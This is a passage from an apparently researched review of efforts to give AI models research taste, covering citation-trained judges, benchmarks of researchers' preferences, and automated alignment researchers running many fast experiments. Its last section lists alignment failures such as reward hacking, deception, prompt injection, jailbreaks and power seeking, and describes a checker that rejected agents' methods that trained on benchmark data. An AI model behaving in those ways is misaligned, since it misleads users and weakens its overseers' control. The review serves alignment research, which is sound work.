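Tong and colleagues got much of the improvement without training the judge on citations. When they used an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the Thinker they trained beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. That is 23 points above the 50% that would mean no improvement, compared with 31.5 points for the full method. Training on citations made a bigger difference on papers from later in 2025, where the win rate was 83.0% with it and 70.5% without it.

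The panel models, like the judge, predicted which of two papers has more citations. Tong and colleagues trust the panel because it was right on 84.4% of their pairs of published papers. But those papers described finished work, whereas the Thinker's abstracts describe work nobody has done. Reviewers in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study also liked an AI agent's ideas until researchers carried them out.

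Agreement among three companies' models is weaker evidence than it seems. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models and human specialists chose which papers to cite from the same selections, with signs of prestige hidden. Models from different companies shared a single pattern of preferences, which could be predicted from the papers' text alone. The researchers did not detect this pattern among the specialists. Scientific Thinker may therefore have learned to write abstracts that language models in general favor. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested its ideas in experiments, so it is unknown whether a researcher who followed them would do better work, or even get more citations.

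### Anticipating what researchers publish

A model could also learn by trying to predict future research. *IdeaTaste* tests this ability in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (learned simulations of an environment). Each AI agent had 20 steps to search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write a proposal. The researchers compared the proposals with 11,566 papers published between January and August 2026.

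One measure compares the reference lists of proposals and published papers. The overlap between two lists is the number of works they share divided by the number of distinct works across both. If a proposal and a published paper each cite 20 works and have 5 in common, their overlap is 5/35, or about 14%. The researchers found the closest published paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each published paper, averaged the overlaps in each direction, and combined the two averages.

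A second measure compares ideas. One model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked which of these features matched between similar documents. Rarer matches counted for more, with a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that feature. A match has a weight of 1 if half of the human papers match on that feature, and 4 if a sixteenth do.

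The researchers measured the human level by scoring the 2026 papers against one another. On average, the models reached about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas. The human level on ideas is low, between about 11% and 14%, because researchers in the same area mostly do different things. The models' average score on ideas was therefore about 2%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because human authors could read other people's 2026 papers as they came out and the agents could not. The benchmark also used none of the strongest models available. But generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not help much, and the scores levelled off well below the human ones.

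A mismatch doesn't show that an idea is bad. One of the 2026 papers concerned language models that are too large for a device's fast memory and have to keep fetching parts from slow storage. Its method was to retrain the part of the model that chooses which other parts to use, so that it would favour ones already loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict from the prompt which parts the model would need. The benchmark counted this as a different approach, but nobody knows whether it would work better or worse.

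In a blinded review, eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers, and the researchers converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The proposals scored almost as well as the papers on presentation (58 against 63) but much worse on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that matched no 2026 paper did particularly badly, trailing unmatched human papers by 26 points on expected success. The researchers conclude that such proposals are mostly weaker directions, not opportunities the field has overlooked.

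That conclusion is plausible, but the reviews probably exaggerate the difference. The reviewers read abstracts, and those of the human papers could report results, which makes success much easier to predict. The reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the human papers, and may have scored the proposals lower for that reason.

The reviews also give a reason not to reward models for matching human work. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 23 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched some of the fewest but received the highest rating of any model, 47, close to the human papers' 49. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

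### Training a model to anticipate a field

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published research for training as well as testing. They gave a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and asked it for a proposal. They then found the ten most similar machine learning papers from the following year, and another model scored how closely the proposal matched each one. The highest score became the proposal's Future Alignment Score.

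Researchers fine-tuned models on proposals that another model had reconstructed from papers published in 2024, along with reasoning that might have led to them. This raised the best model's score on 2025 research from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience generally preferred its proposals to those of the same model without the training. Its proposals won 25 comparisons against proposals reconstructed from real papers, lost 25 and tied 10. A coding agent implemented two of the high-scoring proposals with some human help. One of them, a new prompting method, improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%.

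This is better evidence of quality than Tong and colleagues provide, because people judged the proposals and two of the ideas were tested in experiments. However, the research question in each test came from a paper researchers later published, so the model didn't have to choose a problem, which is the part of research taste that matters most for setting a direction. Before training, the model did almost as well with the question alone (62.6) as with the question and the earlier papers (63.0), so the question supplied most of the useful information.

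### Whether a community's verdict is a standard of taste

The obvious objection to using citations as a training signal is that they measure visibility and fashion. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a review by Tahamtan and Bornmann that links rapid citation to popular topics and high visibility. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that how quickly a paper is cited partly reflects its team's access to computing power or its authors' prestige. If scientists copy most of their references from other papers, as research on misprints suggests, many citations are not independent judgements.

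Tong and colleagues reply that taste is more than personal preference. They cite David Hume, who argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can provide a standard of taste, and Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others might judge. They argue that scientists reach such a verdict over many years by reusing and extending one another's work, and that citations record this verdict.

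This defence has some merit. A researcher who builds on a paper usually has some reason to think it useful, and combining many people's decisions removes much of the inconsistency in individual opinions. The judge's success at predicting review scores also suggests it has learned something about what specialists consider good work. That test was easy, though, because it paired papers near the top of the reviewers' rankings with papers near the bottom.

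But citation counts don't meet Hume's standard very well. He wanted the verdict of qualified judges, whereas a citation counts the same whether it comes from the leading expert on a subject or from someone filling out a reference list. Tong and colleagues also took the citation counts for the 2025 papers in their tests in July 2026, when the oldest had been available for about a year and a half and the newest for only seven months. They note that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential later.

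The judge's success at predicting online attention is ambiguous too. Tong and colleagues treat it as evidence that the judge has learned a general form of scientific taste, but a model that had learned only what attracts attention would also do well, because the attention scores count mentions on social media, in the news and in similar places.

Combining citations with other measures can hide this problem. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers on seven dimensions, including conceptual novelty. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and journal prestige 15.3%. The benchmark weights the other five dimensions by how well each predicted those two. As a result, having more authors from more countries raises a paper's score, even though this is weak evidence that the researchers chose a good problem.

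*IdeaTaste* makes a more modest claim. It uses "research taste" to describe the choices a community makes, and says that closely matching those choices does not by itself imply good research. Wang, Jiang and colleagues admit that their score favours mainstream or incremental directions and can penalise an original proposal that nobody pursues. Both positions are easier to defend than Tong and colleagues', but they give a developer no reason to use the score as a reward.

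Citations may also become less informative as AI writes more of the literature. If authors accept the references models suggest, citation counts will increasingly reflect the preferences those models share. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that combining several models still left more than half of the excess concentration on favoured papers, though the experiment covered only one topic and did not follow what authors did with the suggestions. A judge trained on citations shaped by AI suggestions would partly learn which papers earlier models tended to suggest, and researchers who followed its advice would reinforce the same pattern.

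### What this signal would teach in alignment

arXiv has no subject category for alignment, so alignment papers appear in broad ones such as machine learning and artificial intelligence. Pairing papers by category would often match an alignment paper with one on making models more capable. Many more researchers work on capabilities, so the alignment paper would usually have a smaller audience. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to prefer capabilities research, or alignment research that also improves products.

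A developer could avoid this by pairing alignment papers only with each other, but there would be far fewer pairs. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling improved it by about the same amount. A developer working with a field of only a few thousand papers would miss many of those gains. The field's citation counts would also be easier to distort. If one large laboratory adopted a method and published ten follow-up papers, the method could look like a major advance even if nobody else found it useful.

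Citations would probably also favour problems that many people can work on immediately, since Mahajan and colleagues point out that citation velocity favours improvements other researchers can quickly use. The supervision project would have an advantage over the deception project because other researchers could easily repeat the supervision experiments. A careful study of what it means for a model to hold a belief might be more important and still have few citations after two years.

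The pace of the field makes this worse. Research on reward models is close to alignment, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that 62.2% of citations in reward model papers go to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics. Work that prepares for a failure in future models may have little use until those models exist, and by then researchers may have stopped citing it.

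The most serious problem is that a whole field can be wrong. A judge trained on nineteenth-century physics papers would probably have favoured theories of the aether, though one trained on later papers could have learned from physicists' change of mind. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the correction in alignment could come too late for a judge to learn from it.

Scientific Judge could still be right about most pairs of papers in a field whose researchers share a mistake. Its accuracy would show that it had learned what those researchers believed, including the mistake. Good results on next year's papers would not reveal the problem if researchers were still making the mistake then. The danger is smaller for ideas that researchers can test on current models.

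When nobody knows which direction is right, it is safer for researchers to try several. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cluster around particular patterns and are less diverse than those in human papers. Rewarding a model for predicted citations would probably narrow the range further, since the ideas most like past successes would tend to score highest.

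A team that doesn't treat predicted popularity as a measure of value could still use it to anticipate what other researchers will work on. If a model predicts that many researchers will pursue a direction, they will probably make progress without the team's help. The team might do more good by spending its six months on a problem it considers just as important but few others are likely to choose.

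## Learning from the judgement of experienced researchers

Instead of waiting for results or citations, developers can train a model to predict how experienced researchers would judge a proposal. How well this works depends on how much the researchers agree, and how often they are right when they do.

### Building a benchmark from researchers' preferences

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well models predict researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, whose fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred questions that could have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks on a safety system that nobody has designed tests for. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of automated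 selection, with some human review, left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues believe this made the set higher in quality but less novel, so the benchmark mostly tests taste among fairly conventional ideas.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience then assessed the proposals, with four working on each question. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about six minutes per proposal alone and another four in discussion.

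Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and checking how often the two researchers in the other pair shared it. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so the agreement can't come from one researcher persuading another. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
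|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as would be expected by chance, both before and after discussion. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The rate for those was 68%, but it comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

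For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final set had 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

In most of these pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues therefore picked a random score from the held-out researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the original rater, then checked which proposal scored higher. These comparisons matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, leaving out ties. On the 50 pairs where they could use one other person's scores for both proposals, the match rate was 83%.

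The filters explain much of the rise from 53% to 77%, because they removed the pairs that researchers found hard to judge. A team choosing between two good projects usually faces a hard pair like these. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs in the final set, and agreement on the remaining pairs is about 70%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the labels, so a model that does well has mostly learned to predict those two researchers' judgements, although their colleagues usually agreed with them.

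### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
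| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements come from misreading or from not knowing about an earlier paper, and a short conversation can fix either problem. Those that come from different expectations are harder to resolve, but an experiment could settle some of them.

Researchers may always weigh the same considerations differently. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple study of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it seemed the natural first step. Her partner preferred a more novel idea and thought the simple study merely did what the question asked for. They understood each other's reasons but barely changed their rankings. If a developer trains a model on the majority's preference in cases like this, the model will learn to treat a defensible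 minority view as a mistake.

These causes may also explain why averaging did not improve agreement here, although it made the psychologists' judgements more accurate in Goldberg's study. Baig and colleagues took the scores that strongly confident researchers gave before discussion and averaged them with their partners' scores. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. If one partner has misread a proposal, averaging keeps half of the error, whereas a conversation can remove all of it.

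### Confidence, agreement and being right

In TASTE, researchers' confidence became informative only after they had heard a colleague's objections. Before the discussions, strongly confident researchers agreed with others 59% of the time, and weakly confident ones 56%. That small difference is largely consistent with Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but the value of strong confidence after the discussions seems to conflict with it.

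The data fit two explanations. An opinion that survives objections may be better founded than one that merely feels coherent to the person who holds it. Or discussion may have revealed which proposals had an obvious flaw, such as repeating published work, and researchers became confident about those. In that case, confidence would indicate which comparisons were easy, not that anyone had become better at hard ones.

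In any case, confidence predicted agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones were better. A simple calculation shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Agreement of 77% would mean each is right about 87% of the time, which would be impressive.

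But if the researchers make the same mistakes, they could agree this often while choosing no better than chance, like reviewers who all favour papers with long reference lists. The ten researchers all came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and had presumably read much of the same work. They probably share some mistakes, and more ratings from similar people would not show how many.

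The same calculation limits what a high score on the benchmark could mean. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a judge that always picked the better proposal would score 87%. A model scoring 95% would have to be predicting some of the researchers' mistakes.

### How well models predict the researchers

Current models are far from having that problem. Baig and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of 19 models, meaning how often each picked the proposal labelled better. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59%, Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6-sol at 48%. Because the test had only 92 pairs, only Fable 5's score could be distinguished from guessing, and only narrowly. The test included no models released after July 2026, so it left out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were good at predicting the results of machine learning experiments.

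The researchers had discussed the proposals before giving the scores behind the 77% estimate, while each model worked alone, so it would be unfair to conclude that models have worse taste than individual researchers. When a reader pointed this out on LessWrong, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader doubted that ten minutes per proposal was enough for people to form a considered opinion, and suspected that the models also used too little reasoning and had no web search.

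Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

Baig and colleagues identified two main failings, the first of which is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Part of this change was random, because those models also gave quite different answers when asked the same question twice. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the final scores averaged over both orders.

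Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Researchers and models were both told that every proposal did this well enough, so they should judge the idea itself. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well each one answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average. There were only 18 such pairs, but the failing is plausible in models trained to follow instructions.

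A further analysis suggests that the models had useful information but weighted it wrongly. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgements of importance, which had little relation to the researchers' preferences. Their judgements of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no influence on the models' overall preferences.

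When the models were shown examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as favouring the techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Such a rule could work for a while and then fail when the field took up new techniques.

### Choosing what to do next

The TASTE researchers judged proposals for projects they were not going to carry out. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) instead used the opinions of researchers who had done the work. They gave models the goal and main results of each of 19 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026. The models then chose between two next steps, one that the paper's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. For example, after a project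 on training agents to search biomedical papers, the authors wanted to give the agents tools for following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Eight models each made 80 such choices, with the two options shown in both orders. They picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases, compared with 25% for random answers. They picked the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of cases. In the remaining cases, their choice changed with the order.

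In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable to the models' 45.0% to 67.5%. Scoring each order separately makes the two more comparable, and gives a model half credit for a pair when its choice changes with the order. Scored this way, the models chose the authors' direction between 55% and 76% of the time. Most of the ten people had no degree above a bachelor's, so the pilot does not show how experts would do.

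Always choosing the direction closer to the project description, on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, would have beaten every model. This rule would have picked the authors' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%) without any judgement of which direction was better.

The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. In 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative, compared with about 11 pairs expected if each model had done so independently at the average rate. Some of this overlap may be because the alternative was better. One paper described an assistant that sent tasks to the right specialist agent 90% of the time, and its authors wanted to improve the software that coordinates the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to work on reliability over long tasks, noting that if each step succeeds 90% of the time, all ten steps of a task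 succeed only about 35% of the time. That argument is reasonable, and nobody knows which project would have achieved more.

Trehan and Chopra report how often models agree with a paper's authors, but they don't call this accuracy. A paper's recommendations for future work may not reflect its authors' own taste. Researchers have reasons to leave out their best idea until they have done the work, and to include a few recommendations because reviewers expect them.

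The models did not simply misunderstand whose preference mattered. When Trehan and Chopra asked seven of them to predict what the authors would choose, the models still chose the alternative in 73% of the cases where they had preferred it before, and switched fully to the authors' direction in only 7%.

### Whose taste to learn

If researchers weigh the same qualities differently, a developer could try to learn each researcher's taste separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, developed a method to do this from only 15 comparisons per researcher.

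A language model first scores each proposal on six qualities: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every researcher. The method then predicts a preference between proposals A and B from the differences in their scores:

preference for A = sum of (weight × difference in score) + adjustments from special rules

A positive total means the researcher should prefer A. Suppose A scores 2 points higher on novelty and B scores 1 point higher on generality. A researcher with weights of 0.3 for novelty and 0.4 for generality gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 and prefers A. Another researcher with the same weight for generality but only 0.1 for novelty gets 0.1 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 and prefers B. The special rules cover preferences that depend on context, such as caring about novelty only when the proposal supports its claim to be new.

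The weights start from a general model of scientists' preferences, and training for both this model and the scoring instructions uses hindsight. A student language model judges proposals using only what was known when someone could have written them. A teacher model is also given what happened later, including results, follow-up work and citations, and revises the student's instructions when the student makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues reject any revision that reveals the later outcome or does not improve results on held-out proposals. The student can therefore learn, for instance, to discount a certain kind of novelty claim without being told which projects succeeded.

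They tested the method on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, each of whom made ten further comparisons. The score was the share of comparisons that the method predicted correctly in both orders, with more weight on those where the researcher was confident.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Personal weights and rules, without hindsight training | 0.670 |
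| General preferences only | 0.680 |
| General preferences with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Full method | 0.693 |

Personalising the general model raised the score by 0.013, or roughly one comparison out of 70. Breaking the judgement into separate qualities made a much bigger difference, as it did for forecasting the effects of training data. The hindsight is also less reliable than it sounds, because Fan and colleagues had language models decide which proposals the later evidence favoured.

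Still, two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so a single ranking must be wrong about one of them each time. The method could help researchers find projects that suit them. A trial with 20 researchers from several fields compared its suggestions with those from an ordinary prompt. When the researchers engaged more with one suggestion than the other, it was the method's 68% of the time. But a developer who wants a model to choose directions for a whole field would still have to decide whose weights to use, and couldn't settle that from a record of people's preferences.

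### Rating arguments rather than conclusions

Experts may agree more about the reasons for a choice than about the choice itself. Philosophers who disagree about free will, for example, recognise many of the same arguments as important. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which covers questions that no experiment or proof can settle, including some about AI risk. They collected short texts that each defend a position, together with critiques of those texts, and rated every critique by hand. The ratings cover how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique is correct, clear and free of irrelevant material. Each critique also receives an overall score from 0 to 1.

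In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what somebody believes, so the objection fails, although it sounds right. Three raters scored this critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the hidden moral claim is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. The raters scored that critique between 0.95 and 1.

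A model that reliably noticed this kind of mistake would be useful for choosing research directions. For example, the case for a deception detector might rest on the claim that a detector that works on models trained to lie will also work on models that become deceptive on their own. A good judge of arguments would recognise that an objection to this claim is strong and central, while an objection to the choice of dataset is neither. But nearly every research direction faces strong objections, and rating them well does not show which project is worth six months of work.

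The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives it 60% of the weight in a new index of models' ability to reason about such questions. Another 20% goes to 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mainly about situations where someone can predict a model's behaviour or where the model deals with copies of itself. The remaining 20% measures consistency, for example whether a model ever judges two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The consistency score doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of the answer, but a model can be consistent and wrong.

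Random guessing scores 0 on the index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would get about 85 on the rated arguments, because people's ratings are noisy. With full marks on the other two parts, the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, and the best scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate since late 2024.

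Opus 5 succeeded here but scored 51% on TASTE. The small size of TASTE may explain some of the gap, but the tasks also differ. A critique of an argument can be plainly mistaken, as in Aunt Dahlia's case, while a preference between two sound proposals depends partly on how someone weighs novelty against importance.

The index also relies heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers independently rated some of them and agreed with her much more than models did, so the ratings reflect more than her private opinions. However, a model could get many ratings right just by recognising the writing style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their original dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

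### What imitation can give

An expert's rating of a proposal can be split into three parts:

rating = true value + shared error + individual error

Individual errors, such as those caused by misreadings or passing moods, tend to cancel out over many raters. If *S* is the variance of the shared error and *I* is the variance of the individual errors, the average of *n* ratings has an error variance of *S* + *I*/*n*. If *S* and *I* are both 1, the error variance is 2 for a single rater, 1.1 for the average of ten, and 1.001 for the average of a thousand. A model that learned to predict the average of many ratings perfectly would have the experts' skill and very little of their individual error, but all of their shared error.

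A model that matched experienced researchers' judgement could still be very useful, because experts' time is scarce. Baig and colleagues' system wrote 80 proposals for each of 67 questions before they reduced the number of questions. One researcher spending ten minutes on each proposal would need almost 900 hours to assess all 5,360. A model could do the first sorting and leave researchers more time for the best candidates, but none of the models that Baig and colleagues tested was accurate enough to do this.

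Using such a model to pick the best from thousands of proposals would be riskier, because the winner may be one that experts overrate. Baig and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, but did the selecting themselves. They generated 40 proposals with a model, chose the two they liked best, and entered them in a real selection round for the Fellows Program without disclosing their origin. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that they were machine-written. Baig and colleagues conclude that models can produce good proposals, but also that people with limited time are not very good at judging them.

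Better imitation of experts would not correct the errors they share. The experts surveyed about emergent misalignment failed to predict it, and a model that imitated them perfectly would have failed too. To predict it, the model would have needed to learn from something the experts had not yet seen, such as the result of the experiment.

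## Replacing judgement with many fast experiments

When an experiment takes little time and compute, a team can run it instead of trying to predict the result. Some researchers therefore doubt that AI systems need much research taste. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that the "sheer volume of ideas" could make up for poor taste. Agents running many such experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found directly.

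Some arithmetic shows when this could work. If each idea independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas succeeds, but only one in fifty of an agent's. The expert needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the agent needs about 150. The agent's poor taste is a severe handicap if each attempt takes a month, but hardly matters if each takes half an hour on one processor.

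The formula assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded and that the attempts are really different. If all 150 ideas are versions of one approach that can't work, they will all fail.

Jaffe and Sherburn build a similar trade-off into their compute-based measure of experimental taste. Their best model cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so for the same money even a model with much worse taste could make many more attempts. But they point out that running experiments in parallel is not equivalent to running them in sequence, because a larger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

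The blog post *Alignment is not solved* proposes letting models try many things that someone with better taste would have ruled out, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. Replication can show that a result is real, but picking out the interesting results still takes judgement. NeurIPS reviewers were poor at identifying the best papers even when the work was finished. Filtering is much easier when a program can score every attempt, as in the two main studies of this approach.

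### Nine agents on the supervision problem

The agents that recovered 97% of the performance gap in the supervision problem come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 set up as automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments with little human help. They worked for five days and shared findings and code with one another.

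The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, after learning only from a weak model's predictions. The measure of success was:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 75%, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, or 0.75 of it.

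The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two human researchers, who recovered 23%. They spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and have their predictions scored on the test data as often as they liked. But the difference is large enough to be interesting despite these advantages.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected to fail. One odd-looking method kept only the half of the training examples where the weak model's answers best matched how the strong model internally grouped the examples, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap. A team following the researchers' expectations might never have tried such methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think it is debatable whether automated research needs "taste or just diversity", if taste means only picking directions that turn out well.

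To make the agents try different ideas, Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents, without assigned starting points, soon concentrated on a few similar ideas. Anthropic reports that this team made much less progress than the first, though it still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Because there was only one team of each kind, luck may explain part of the difference.

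Quick experiments reduced the need to choose well in advance, but the agents still needed judgement about what to try next. In smaller development runs, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, and the agents did much worse with it. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and committing to them wasted compute. Agents without a fixed plan ran a small test of a doubtful assumption before starting a full training run. They could also read the training records of a failed attempt, fix the fault and try again, whereas a search based only on scores might have dropped the idea.

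The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of extracting the model's preferences, so a better attempt might work. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

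### Ten failures and a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then searched in parallel for a way to train the failure out of a small open model.

In each round, an agent read the survey and the earlier results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. Another model checked the code and rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a larger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it and posted the result for all five agents to read. The search ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped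 improving.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each one, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. Suppose a method improves two benchmarks and leaves a third at its baseline:

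| Benchmark | Baseline | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 / 0.40 = 0 |

The ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.50 × 0.50 × 0, which is 0. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score above 0. If the method raised benchmark C to 0.65, closing 0.125 of the gap, the overall score would rise to about 0.31. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

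The agents made progress on all ten failures. The table gives the figures Chen, Wen and Kirchner report for each. Its last column compares the search with ideas from human researchers, who covered seven of the failures.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents' best method | Hours to pass best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 0.0 |
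| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No human ideas |
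| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

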